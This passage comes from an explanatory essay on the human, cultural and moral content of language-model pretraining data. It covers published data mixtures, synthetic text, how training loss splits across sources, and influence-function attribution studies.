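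Human checks suggest caution about the cultural tags in particular. Three people tagged a subset in each of seven languages or scripts, and the team measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For English, the three people agreed at 0.32 on what kind of cultural content a text had, and Command A agreed with their majority at 0.27. Agreement was much higher on which place a text described, at 0.90 and 0.94 respectively. The definition of cultural content is also broad enough to include half of all finance pages. Knowledge and general culture make up most of the tagged material, so a high cultural share means many mentions of dishes, festivals and places, and less about how people should treat one another.

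India is the most common place in both the pretraining sample and the example answers, perhaps partly because equal quotas per language favour a country with many languages. Only one African and one South American country are among the 50 most common places in the pretraining sample. Among English cultural texts that mention a place, 18% are about the United States, 8% about India and 4% about the United Kingdom. Portuguese texts are mostly about Brazil (74%), and Spanish ones are about Spain (32%) more often than Mexico (13%). As the team added languages, the number of places kept rising, but the share of cultural text soon levelled off.

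### What a model produces for cultures with little text

The uneven coverage affects what a model can say. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) gave OLMo-7B, an earlier Olmo model, openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat". They collected 300 continuations about food and 300 about clothing for each of 110 cultures, then searched Dolma, the model's pretraining corpus, for the source of each association.

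Li and colleagues count a document as linking a dish to a culture if it mentions both within the span of text the model reads at once, and mentions that culture at least as often as all others combined. If it mentions the culture less often than that, but at least half as often as the others combined, the dish has to appear within about two sentences of the culture. For each culture, they divide the number of linking documents by the number of all documents that mention the dish. If one culture's score is far higher than the others', they conclude that the model memorised the association. Biryani passes this test for India, while roast turkey doesn't pass for any culture. The method agreed fairly well with the views of people born in eight countries on which items were emblematic, but it also picked up items no one would call emblematic, such as business suits for Japan.

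Cultures that appear in more documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Some of this correlation is probably built into the method, because a culture with few documents has few chances to stand out. Still, the gaps between cultures are wide. Almost half of the continuations about Mexican food named a memorised dish, and none of those about Trinidadian food did. Of the 110 cultures, 97 had at least one memorised food, with an average of eleven, but only 45 had any memorised clothing.

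Without a memorised association, the model mostly gives generic answers. Items like chicken, rice, jeans and shirts, which it produced for at least half of all cultures, accounted for 79% of the food responses and 91% of the clothing responses. Nearly all the generic clothing words appear at least a thousand times as often in Dolma as the culture-specific ones. The model also attributes one culture's items to another, for instance by describing a South Korean neighbour as wearing a kimono. It was more likely to name another culture's dishes for cultures with few documents about food (a rank correlation of −0.52), and those dishes tended to come from cultures with many such documents.

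All this evidence concerns knowledge and comes from one small model. A model could have no information about Trinidadian cooking and still give sound answers about how to treat a Trinidadian neighbour. But the evidence does show that a model can be trained on a large amount of text about people and still learn little about most of the world's peoples in particular.

### Moral language

There appears to be no published count of moral language across a large pretraining corpus. Searching for words like "fair", "cruel" and "duty" would give a misleading count, because such words often appear in passages that make no moral argument. For *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,500 short German passages, each containing at least one word from a list of 3,000 associated with morality. In most of the data, only 18% of the passages used a moral value to support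 a demand. The word "poverty", for example, can appear in an attack on a mayor who ignores poor children or in a neutral description of a survey. Word lists also miss some moral language. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe the existing lists as incomplete and fragile, and add that automatic detectors generalise poorly from one kind of text to another.

Human readers also have trouble identifying moral content. When three experts reread the passages first classed as neutral in the test portion of Becker and colleagues' German data, they found 278 more moral appeals. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) used 250,000 judgements by nearly 700 people of whether tweets, news and Reddit comments expressed concern with care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. They estimated the true labels statistically, giving more weight to reliable annotators. Compared with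 those estimates, the average person missed 53% of the moral content and three large language models missed 19%, though the models raised more false alarms (16% against 10%). These figures are approximate because the true labels were estimated from the judgements of people who disagreed.

Errors of this size would distort a count badly. Suppose a share $p$ of documents really expresses a given moral concern, and a classifier misses a fraction $m$ of them and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest. The share it reports is

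$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

If the true share is 5%, a language model with these average error rates would produce an estimate of 19%, and human readers would produce one of 12%. If the true share is 50%, the estimates would be 48% and 29%. Solving the equation for $p$ corrects these estimates, but only if the error rates are accurate. If the model's false-alarm rate on web pages were actually 12% instead of 16%, an estimate of 19% would mean a true share of about 11%, not 5%. A usable count would therefore need a random sample of the corpus, including its product pages and manuals, with several careful readers per document to measure the errors there. It would also have to separate text that expresses a moral judgement from text that reports someone else's.

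### Words for thoughts and feelings

Words such as "thinks" and "wants" are easier to search for, and there is some evidence that they matter. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested models on short stories in which one character moves an object while another either watches or is away. The last sentence says either where the second character thinks the object is or where he looks for it, but stops before naming the place. The team compared the probabilities a model gave to the old and new locations. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model leaned towards the old location, even when the second character had watched the move. The effect emerged late in pretraining. The model seems to have learned that writers often use "thinks" when a belief is wrong, and to apply this where it doesn't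 fit.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models and found that the word also affects people, to a degree within the range seen across the models. However, people were more sensitive than the models to what the character had seen. Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in language could in principle explain the effect of the word but not people's greater sensitivity to the character's knowledge.

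No count of such words across a pretraining corpus seems to exist either, and a simple search would be hard to interpret. It would count "I think it opens at nine", where "think" is a hedge, and "the compiler wants a semicolon", which isn't about a mind. It would miss "she slammed the door", which conveys anger without naming it. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) come closest to a proper count in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*. They trained a classifier to rate three-sentence passages from Dolma on several aspects of storytelling, including how central a character's thoughts and feelings are, from 1 (no reference to them) to 5 (they dominate the passage). Across 13 million passages, the ratings for both thoughts and feelings cluster near 1.

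Those ratings probably overstate the average for the corpus. Johnson and colleagues chose three-quarters of the passages because they resembled stories, and left out code, mathematics and scientific papers. But the scale measures how much a passage focuses on a character's mind, so an editorial on what a city owes its tenants might score low even if it is full of moral opinion.

The ratings also show that subject labels are a weak guide to this kind of content. Averaged over all twelve storytelling measures, the spread of scores within a single topic was 92% as wide as in the whole sample, and within a single format it was 89% as wide. Some topics do differ, as passages on social life and literature tend to follow a character's point of view, while those on history and on crime and law tend not to. But a researcher who wanted to know how much of a corpus is about what people think and feel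 would have to rate the passages themselves rather than rely on topic or format labels.

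## What share of a whole training run is web text, code, mathematics or synthetic text

Most of the counts so far describe web pages, which are only part of a model's training data. The rest is source code, mathematics, academic papers and, increasingly, text that other models wrote. The narrow human share is a quarter of ordinary web text, but it may be a fifth of one training run and less than a tenth of another.

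### Published mixtures

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) breaks down the 23.8 trillion tokens used to train a model from November 2026. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) does the same for Soofi S, a model built by a publicly funded German consortium, and lists every source in every phase. Ettinger and colleagues give a similar account of Olmo 3. The last row of the table shows an older data mix for comparison, taken from the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) by the chipmaker NVIDIA.

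| Model and stage | Tokens (trillions) | English web (%) | Code (%) | Mathematics and science (%) | Other languages (%) | Synthetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (2026) | 23.8 | 35.0 | 35.5 | 23.9 | 5.0 | Not separated |
| Soofi S (2026), main phase | 20.0 | 50.3 | 14.6 | 6.0, plus 10.4 reasoning | 7.2 | Not separated |
| Soofi S, late phase | 6.6 | 36.4 | 16.4 | 5.2, plus 11.8 reasoning | 15.3 | Not separated |
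| Olmo 3 (2025), pretraining | 5.9 | 76.1 | 6.9 | 3.4, plus 13.6 academic PDFs | English only | None added |
| Olmo 3, mid-training | 0.1 | 27.5 | 20.0 | 19.2 | Not separated | 57.5 |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 9.0 | 70, including books and papers | 15 | Not separated | 15 | Not separated |

The rows don't add up to 100, because some small categories are missing and synthetic text overlaps with the other columns.

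There is no standard mix. Olmo 3 was trained on eleven times as much web text as code, while Beam, a year later, was trained on slightly more code than English web text. Some of the difference comes from repetition. Web pages in all languages made up 52% of the 13.7 trillion distinct tokens Beam's developers had, but only 40% of what the model trained on. This is because the developers went through the code 2.3 times on average, the science and mathematics 2.1 times, and the English web pages 1.5 times, and they left out more than a quarter of the web pages in other languages.

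Developers also define these categories differently. The largest source of code for Soofi S, supplying about 38% of the code in the main phase, is a set of web pages that contain code, including tutorials, blog posts and question-and-answer threads. A post in which someone explains a bug to a stranger counts as code here, but would count as web text in a corpus that didn't separate such pages out.

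### From the web to the whole run

We can make a first estimate of how much of a run is about humans by multiplying the web's share of the run by the human share of the web. Web pages make up 76.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, and the narrow human share of the web is 25.5%, so the narrow human share of the run is 0.761 × 25.5%, or 19.4%. The broad human share of the web is 84.4%, which gives 64.2% of the run. The next table shows the same calculation for the two newer models, with the main and late phases of Soofi S combined.

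| Model | English web (%) | Narrow (%) | Middle (%) | Broad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 76.1 | 19.4 | 33.3 | 64.2 |
| Soofi S, both phases | 46.9 | 12.0 | 20.5 | 39.6 |
| Beam | 35.0 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 29.5 |

These figures are a little low because they count nothing outside the English web as being about people. The academic PDFs in Olmo 3 are the easiest omission to correct, because *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to choose data mixtures, includes token counts by topic for nearly the same collection. About 14% of the text in those PDFs falls under the narrow topics and 48% under the broad ones. Including it raises Olmo 3's narrow share to about 21% and its broad share to about 71%. If Beam's pages in other languages resemble its English ones, they would add 1.3 percentage points to its narrow share.

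Beam's share is lower than Olmo 3's, but its run was four times as long, so by this estimate its training included more text on the narrow topics, about 2.1 trillion tokens compared with about 1.2 trillion. If a model's cultural prior depends on the amount of text about people rather than the proportion, Beam's should be stronger.

### Whether the web part is typical

All of this assumes that the web pages in a training run have the same mix of subjects as the crawl that Wettig and colleagues labelled. Developers often change that mix on purpose. Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, report that Meta reduced the proportion of arts and entertainment pages for Llama 3.1 (2024). When the researchers made a similar cut to entertainment for models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average test score rose by 1.09%. Increasing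 science, health and relationships together raised it by 1.74%.

Entertainment makes up 8.1% of web text. Deleting every entertainment page would raise the narrow share of the remaining text only slightly, from 25.5% to 27.7%. The middle share, which includes entertainment, would fall from 43.8% to 38.8%.

A search for the best mixture can change the proportions much more. The experiments in *Olmix* began with web pages that had already passed a quality filter, alongside PDFs, code, mathematics and Wikipedia. Before any adjustment, the narrow topics made up 33% of the web text, about what Wettig and colleagues found for the same kind of filter. *Olmix* then used the same kind of search as Olmo 3's developers to find the mixture with the best scores on mathematics, code and question-answering. Politics fell from 9.8% of the whole mixture to 3.5%, and one set of mathematical web pages rose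 from 0.5% to 13.6%.

In that mixture, narrow topics make up a smaller share of the web text, 24%, and web text drops from 80% of the mixture to 53%. As a result, the narrow topics' share of the whole mixture, including PDFs, falls by half, from 28% to 14%. A version of the search that used less compute by reusing earlier results lowered that share to 11%, and the narrow share of the web text to 18%.

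Olmo 3's final corpus kept far more web text than either of these mixtures, but its developers' search also greatly increased the share of web pages about science and software development. Their quality filter probably moved the narrow share in the other direction. If the narrow topics make up between 18% and 33% of Olmo 3's web text, those pages contribute between 14% and 25% of the run, and the first estimate of 19.4% is near the middle of that range. Because the corpus is public, anyone with enough computing power could count these pages instead of estimating their share.

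These searches may undervalue ordinary web text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) found that mathematics and example answers helped small models quickly and then stopped helping, while web text became more useful as models grew. *Olmix* searched with models of 30 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the larger Olmo 3 model. A developer who trusts such a search may remove more text about people than a large model's test scores would justify.

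### Who writes synthetic text

In a count by subject, a rewritten page would fall into much the same category as the original, even though a person did not write all of its words. How much of a synthetic text comes from a person depends on how the developer made it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's account of a model it trained on 25 trillion tokens, describes several methods.

NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen models to revise Wikipedia articles for clarity and formatting. It also had them rephrase web pages of fairly good quality from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, using five prompts, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. It machine-translated other pages into English from nine languages. In all three cases, the subject and claims came from a person, but a model chose most of the words.

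The human contribution is smaller in the data for scientific reasoning. A large Qwen model read a passage from a web page and wrote a difficult question inspired by it. It then answered the question without seeing the passage again, writing out its reasoning. NVIDIA collected 31.7 billion tokens this way, and the original writers supplied little more than the topic. For computer code, a model wrote dialogues about real source files between a fictional teacher and a fictional student who doesn't understand something.

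Rewriting can also remove the people from a text while keeping its facts. One source in Olmo 3's mid-training data consists of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from posts and replies on academic Reddit forums. The original replies were addressed to particular people and may have been patient or scornful, but the questions keep the answers and lose most of that. This source makes up 5.9% of the mid-training tokens, more than a quarter of the share made up by ordinary web pages.

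Choosing which pages to rewrite also introduces a preference. After NVIDIA had started training, its team noticed that its quality filters were giving high scores to translated pages the team considered uninformative, such as everyday conversations and advertisements. Before releasing the data, the team ran another filter that removed about a tenth of the translated set, and test scores improved slightly. Everyday conversations are some of the best evidence in a corpus of how people treat one another, though they may well be uninformative about subjects such as chemistry.

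*Nemotron-H* (2025), an earlier NVIDIA report, describes 230 billion synthetic tokens in the style of questions and answers. Three-quarters were mathematics, and only 21 billion covered general knowledge. NVIDIA also used a model to expand a collection of mathematical web pages from 14 billion tokens to more than 100 billion. *K2-Horizon* describes far more synthetic text, about 10 trillion tokens, or some 45% of the 22 trillion that most of its models trained on. Nearly 17% of the corpus consists of problems with written-out reasoning. The developers didn't check most of this material, so the mathematical solutions may be wrong and the code may not run. They worried mainly that the text would be too repetitive, which they tested by compressing it, since repetitive text compresses better. Their final data compressed about as well as natural web pages and code.

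Olmo 3's developers, by contrast, built the main corpus from text they had collected rather than generated, though it includes whatever chatbot output was already on the web. The synthetic share of pretraining data in recent open models therefore ranges from close to nothing to nearly half. A model at the upper end can no longer be accurately described as "trained on human writing", though much of its synthetic data still derives from something a person wrote.

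### What changes in mid-training

When Olmo 3 moves from its main corpus to mid-training, web pages fall from 76.1% of the tokens to 27.5%, and nearly a fifth of the web tokens that remain come from a crawl chosen for science and mathematics. Code rises from 6.9% to 20.0%, and synthetic mathematics makes up 19.2%. If the other web pages have an average mix of subjects, they contribute a narrow human share of about 6%, compared with 19.4% in the main corpus. The true figure is somewhat higher, because some of the synthetic question-and-answer text must also be about people.

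This hardly changes the total for Olmo 3, because 100 billion tokens is less than 2% of the run. The late phase of Soofi S affects its total more, because it takes up a quarter of that model's training. English web text falls from 50.3% to 36.4% of the mix, and example answers rise from 3.5% to 8.5%. Mathematics falls slightly, code gains less than two percentage points, and the largest increase is in German, which doubles. Some of the German is natural web text and some is machine translation. Nemotron 3 Nano's mix switched mainly to high-quality sources such as Wikipedia when training was 94% complete. Late training usually has less ordinary web text, but what replaces it depends on what the developer wants the model to be good at.

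The last stage for Soofi S, which trained it to handle very long documents, relied least on web text. Example answers made up 73% of the data pool for that stage, and more than half of them were mathematical.

### How much computing goes to reinforcement learning

Shares of text describe only the part of training in which the model learns to predict text. As reinforcement learning grows, pretraining makes up a smaller share of the whole run, and few developers publish how large that share is.

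Ettinger and colleagues write that developing the base model used over 90% of their total compute. After the first release, however, they continued the reinforcement learning of their larger reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours. Pretraining that model on 5.5 trillion tokens, at 1,960 tokens per second per processor, took about 780,000 processor-hours. If the processors were alike, the extension used about a seventh as much processor time as pretraining. Its share of the arithmetic may have been smaller, because generating answers one token at a time often leaves processors partly idle.

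NVIDIA also reports that it greatly increased the computing it used for post-training Nemotron 3 Nano, including its first large-scale reinforcement learning for such a model, but it doesn't give the amount as a fraction of pretraining. The figures for Olmo 3 aren't a reliable guide to commercial models, whose developers may use far more computing for post-training.

### What closed laboratories disclose

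The calculation can't be done for the best-known commercial models, because their developers don't publish the web's share of the run. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI declined to disclose how it had built the dataset. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) listed the kinds of data used, including public web pages, licensed data, data from users who had agreed to share it, and text generated inside the company, but not how much there was of each. Droste and colleagues complain that most releases of model weights also document their training with little more than a total token count.

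*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of how disclosure changes from one model release to the next, distinguishes several things a developer might reveal about its data, including its total size, its mix of languages, and its proportions of different domains, such as news, social media and code. Only the domain proportions would support an estimate like the ones above. To check the estimate, outsiders would need either direct access to the corpus or a description detailed enough to rebuild it. Soofi S nearly meets that standard. Its developers say outsiders could reconstruct about 99% of the mixture, and the main exception is a commercial archive of 193 million German newspaper and trade-press articles.

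The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, a developer selects a broad size range for its text, the highest being over 10 trillion tokens. The developer also describes the types of content, names the large public datasets it used, lists the web domains it scraped most heavily, and states whether it trained on synthetic data.

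None of this gives the proportions of web text, code and mathematics in the run. The list of domains offers some hints, but a blogging site on it could host pages about almost anything, and a ranking by amount scraped doesn't show how often the developer later repeated or discarded the pages. The best available guess for a closed model is to assume it has the same mixture as an open one. Olmo 3's mixture gives a narrow human share of about 19% and Beam's gives about 9%, and no public information shows which is closer.

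## Why the share of text is not the share of learning

The narrow topics supply about a fifth of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, but they may account for more or less than a fifth of what the model learned. Some tokens change a network's weights much more than others, and a model often learns things from a page that have little to do with the page's subject.

### Splitting the training loss

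The average penalty per token, called the loss, divides exactly among kinds of text. If kind $i$ supplies a share $p_i$ of the tokens, and the model's average loss on it is $L_i$, the total loss is

$$L = \sum_i p_i L_i.$$

*Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of ways to choose a data mixture, also uses a weight and an average loss for each domain. The losses below are in nats, which use natural logarithms instead of base 2, so one nat is about 1.44 bits.

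Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus is 80% prose and 20% code. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 10.8, on both. Training lowers the loss to 2.5 on prose and 1.0 on code, which is more predictable.

| | Prose | Code | Prose as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Loss that remains | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.00 | 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 | 91% |
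| Loss removed | 0.8 × 8.3 = 6.64 | 0.2 × 9.8 = 1.96 | 77% |

Either 91% or 77% could reasonably be called prose's share of the learning. The loss removed shows where the model has improved since training began, while the remaining loss shows where it still predicts badly, and so where further training might change it most.

Neither figure is quite right, however. The loss removed gives full credit for very crude lessons, such as that "the" is a common word. The loss that remains includes errors that no amount of training could fix, since a novelist may call a character Anna or Maria and nothing earlier in the book settles which. *Sheared LLaMA* (2023) uses a standard formula that separates out this part:

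$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (weights), $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Unpredictable tokens produce weight updates in many different directions, which mostly cancel over a long training run.

One way to avoid the problem of $E$ is to measure how much the loss still falls as models get larger. *Sheared LLaMA* estimates losses for two hypothetical models in Meta's LLaMA 2 family, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The larger model's loss is lower by 0.13 nats per token on Wikipedia, 0.11 on books, 0.09 on web pages and 0.06 on code. By this measure, models have less left to learn from a token of code than from a token of prose, but the gap is far smaller than the remaining losses suggest.

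### The same sum for real models

*DataFlex* (2026) reports everything needed to repeat the calculation for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on six billion tokens of SlimPajama, a public corpus. The last column assumes that the model initially assigned equal probability to each of about 150,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 11.9.

| Source | Share of tokens (%) | Final loss (nats) | Share of remaining loss (%) | Share of loss removed (%) |
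|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 54.1 | 4.28 | 54.7 | 53.7 |
| C4 (also web pages) | 28.7 | 4.53 | 30.8 | 27.6 |
| GitHub code | 4.2 | 2.64 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Books | 3.7 | 4.78 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Scientific papers | 3.4 | 3.51 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Wikipedia | 3.1 | 3.55 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 2.8 | 3.40 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

The weighted losses add up to 4.23, close to the 4.22 that *DataFlex* reports for the whole corpus. Code's share of the learning is about twice as large by one measure as by the other. The model was barely trained, though, and did no better than chance on MMLU. In a longer run on 30 billion tokens, code's share of the remaining loss was 3.6%, so the small shares vary from run to run.

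In better models, the loss on code is even lower relative to the loss on prose. *Sheared LLaMA* estimates that the 2.7-billion-parameter model's loss is 0.69 nats on code and 2.03 on both books and C4. With SlimPajama's proportions, code would supply only 1.6% of that model's remaining loss. *Chameleon* (2025) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of the same seven sources, so code was 14% of the text. The paper's results imply that code supplied about 6% of the remaining loss, while the two web sources and books, which were 43% of the text, supplied 60% of the loss.

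*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested finished base models on text published too recently for them to have trained on it. A model that predicts a text well can compress it into fewer bits, so the paper measured the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The larger Olmo 3 model compressed English fiction to 9.6% of its original size, the highest percentage among the 14 kinds of text tested. It compressed news to 8.1%, Python to 4.9% and C++ to 4.1%.

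These figures matter most for a model trained on a lot of code. In Beam's mixture, English web pages and code each make up about 35% of the tokens. Web pages would account for roughly 43% of Beam's remaining loss and code for 26%, assuming that web pages are as hard to predict as news, that tokens are about equally long in every kind of text, and that Beam predicts about as well as Olmo 3. Counting tokens may therefore understate how much of the later training goes into predicting prose.

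None of this is enough to correct the narrow human share, because the published losses are broken down by source rather than by subject. Common Crawl, for example, contains both divorce forums and physics notes, but *DataFlex* reports a single loss for all of it.

### What one kind of text teaches about another

A model can also get better at predicting one kind of text by reading another. In each step of training, the weights move a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the total loss fastest. To a good approximation, the loss on kind $j$ then changes by

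$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta \sum_i p_i \,(\nabla L_i \cdot \nabla L_j).$$

The gradient $\nabla L_i$ is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how fast the loss on text of kind $i$ rises as that weight increases. The dot product $\nabla L_i \cdot \nabla L_j$ is large when both gradients are large and point the same way. A kind's contribution therefore depends on its share, on how much the model still has to learn from it, and on how much of what the model learns from it also applies to other text. If the dot product is negative, learning from one kind makes the model worse at the other.

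*Chameleon* estimates overlap between sources by averaging a small model's internal state over each source and checking how well the other sources can reproduce that average. It gives more weight to sources that share a lot with the rest. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, this weighting lowered perplexity on C4 from 34.7 to 29.6 but barely changed it on code, from 2.91 to 2.94. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.)

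Skills can carry over between human and technical subjects. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) found that, among the examples used to fine-tune a model, hard mathematics problems and easy coding problems improved reasoning in both fields. *Procedural Pretraining* began training with sequences of balanced brackets, which have no subject matter. This raised accuracy from 10% to 98% on a test of finding one item in a long passage. A model presumably needs the same skill to follow a story, for example to remember who was in the room when a character moved the keys.

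Learning can also transfer in the other direction. A thread about a broken boiler belongs to Home & Hobbies, but it could help a model predict how people apologise, complain or admit a mistake in threads on other topics.

### Repetition, redundancy and grammar

Developers often train on small, valued sources several times, as the developers of Olmo 3 did with code. If a source makes up 1% of the distinct text and the model reads it five times, it supplies 4.8% of the training tokens. The later readings teach less than the first, because the model already predicts much of the text, and some of what it learns is the exact wording. *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing* (2024) warns that concentrating on a few domains with limited text risks overfitting, which means learning particular documents at the expense of general patterns. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the best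 mixture of topics, they capped each topic at 6.5 times its natural share to avoid running out of documents.

Redundancy has a similar effect even when no text is deliberately repeated. Removing duplicates still leaves many similar pages, such as the thousands of product pages an online shop may build from one template. Once a model has learned the template, only the names and prices still add to its loss, and they are mostly unpredictable. Text about people can be just as repetitive, as in match reports or messages of condolence. A token count gives the thousandth such page as much weight as the first, although the model has less left to learn from it.

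Even on a page with no duplicates, most tokens have little to do with the subject. In the sentence "The tenant asked the landlord to return the deposit before the end of the month," eight of the fifteen words are "the", "to", "before" or "of". Only "tenant", "landlord" and "deposit" identify the topic, and a model could learn the sentence's structure from a page about gearboxes.

Models learn grammatical structure very early. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Olmo 2 passed 80% on a test of English grammar after only 0.05% of its training tokens. The same fraction of Olmo 3's corpus would be about three billion tokens. Olmo 2 also learned during pretraining to track what characters in a story believe, but it remained unreliable when the story's wording changed. So for most of pretraining, a model has little left to learn from the grammatical words in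 a text, whatever the text is about.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

The most direct way to find out what a document taught a model would be to delete it, train the model again and compare the two. Nobody can do this for billions of documents. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

1. Choose an output, such as a sentence the model wrote, and calculate how each weight would have to change to make that output more probable.
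2. Calculate how giving one training document slightly more weight would push each of the model's weights.
3. Correct for the rest of the corpus, which holds some weights in place more firmly than others.
4. Multiply the two lists of changes together, weight by weight, and add up the results.

A high score means that more emphasis on the document would make the output more likely, and a negative score means the opposite. In symbols, the influence of document $z$ on output $q$ is

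$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

$H$, the Hessian, describes how the average loss curves around the trained weights, and $H^{-1}$ makes the correction in step 3. Without $H^{-1}$, the formula reduces to the dot product above. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers can only approximate it for a large model.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They searched a sample of five million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens, for text that influenced answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. They used a sample because searching the whole pretraining corpus for a single question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining itself.

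The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero, and the influential documents tended to show a method. For questions about the slope of a line, documents giving the formula or a program to calculate it appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others, whereas each factual question depended on a mostly separate set of documents.

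Pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common among the documents that most influenced answers to mathematical questions as in the sample as a whole. Code from other sources was about twice as common. Both were also over-represented among the documents that made the right answer less likely. Sorting by subject would put much of Stack Exchange under software, which would not show its influence on arithmetic.

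The researchers acknowledge that their sample may have missed rare documents that mattered more, and that their calculation left out the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. The results also occasionally made no sense. For one mathematical question, for example, the top-ranked document was unrelated to the prompt.

### Moral and social answers

Researchers have done much less work of this kind on moral or social behaviour. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced more than 26,000 English answers that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model gave to moral questions by searching an index of its training data for phrases from the answers. More than 90% of the matching documents came from a general web crawl, and 96% came from pretraining rather than later stages of training.

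That first figure is less informative than it looks because the crawl was also by far the largest source in the index. It is more informative that only about 3% of the words in the answers matched the retrieved passages verbatim, and that correct answers overlapped with the training text no more than wrong ones. The model was evidently not copying its moral reasoning. But a model could learn from a document that breaking a promise is wrong without repeating any of its phrases, so matching phrases is not a test of influence. Farid and colleagues say that their matches don't establish causes.

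*Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of how wording affects models' reasoning about animal welfare, cites one result about causes. Another team found in 2026 that Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates influenced a model's predictions, and that passages about companies' specific commitments had more total influence than scorecards rating the companies. This shows that attribution can connect particular text to output on a moral subject, though a model's predictions about animal welfare could change without a change in how much it cares about animal welfare.

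### Testing attribution by retraining

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the right documents in pretraining data. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical construction or supported a certain fact, then trained the model again. If the new model could no longer handle the construction or recall the fact, they knew the removed text had taught it, and could check whether influence functions applied to the original model picked out that text. They used small GPT-2-style models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

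For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked results contained the same construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure with the largest model was 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", the figure was at most 35%. With the model trained on Wikipedia, most of the top results for such facts mentioned only one of the two names, and about a fifth were fragments like a place and a date, probably because the scoring method favours very short text.

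The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts its corpus covered. After the team removed the supporting sentences and retrained the model, it failed on 261 of those facts and still got the other 400 or so right. Some supporting sentences may have slipped through the filter, and some answers may have been lucky guesses. Even so, a model seems able to learn much about a subject without the text most directly about it.

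### Why the scores don't add up to shares

Attribution methods can't yet calculate the influence of every document on a model's behaviour and add up the scores by topic to show, for example, that 30% of its honesty came from text about religion. The computation required is only part of the reason.

Influence scores describe the effect of changing one document, and when documents overlap, their scores don't sum to their combined effect. Suppose two pages each explain a rule well enough for a model to learn it. Deleting either one changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, but deleting both removes the rule. The problem is worst for the most widely shared human norms, such as thanking a host or keeping a promise, because countless pages teach them. Each page would have a tiny score even if the model had learned the norm entirely from such pages.

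A value such as honesty is also harder to specify than an answer. An influence function needs a definite quantity, usually the probability of a particular piece of text, but honesty is a pattern across thousands of replies. Ruis and colleagues could handle only about 80 questions at once because they had to store a set of gradients as large as the model for each question. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Kowal and others found in 2026 that the usual calculation tends to pick out text related to a reply's general content rather than to the trait being studied. Measuring influence on the model's internal representation of the trait worked better.

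The choice of attribution method also matters. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick whichever one supports the claim they want to make. Retraining provides a check, but it takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, needed about 5,700 hours of processor time to validate its attributions that way.

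For social abilities, researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing a whole kind of text at once and comparing the resulting models. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) listed this among the experiments still to be done, as a way to find out which kinds of pretraining text improve a model's understanding of other minds.

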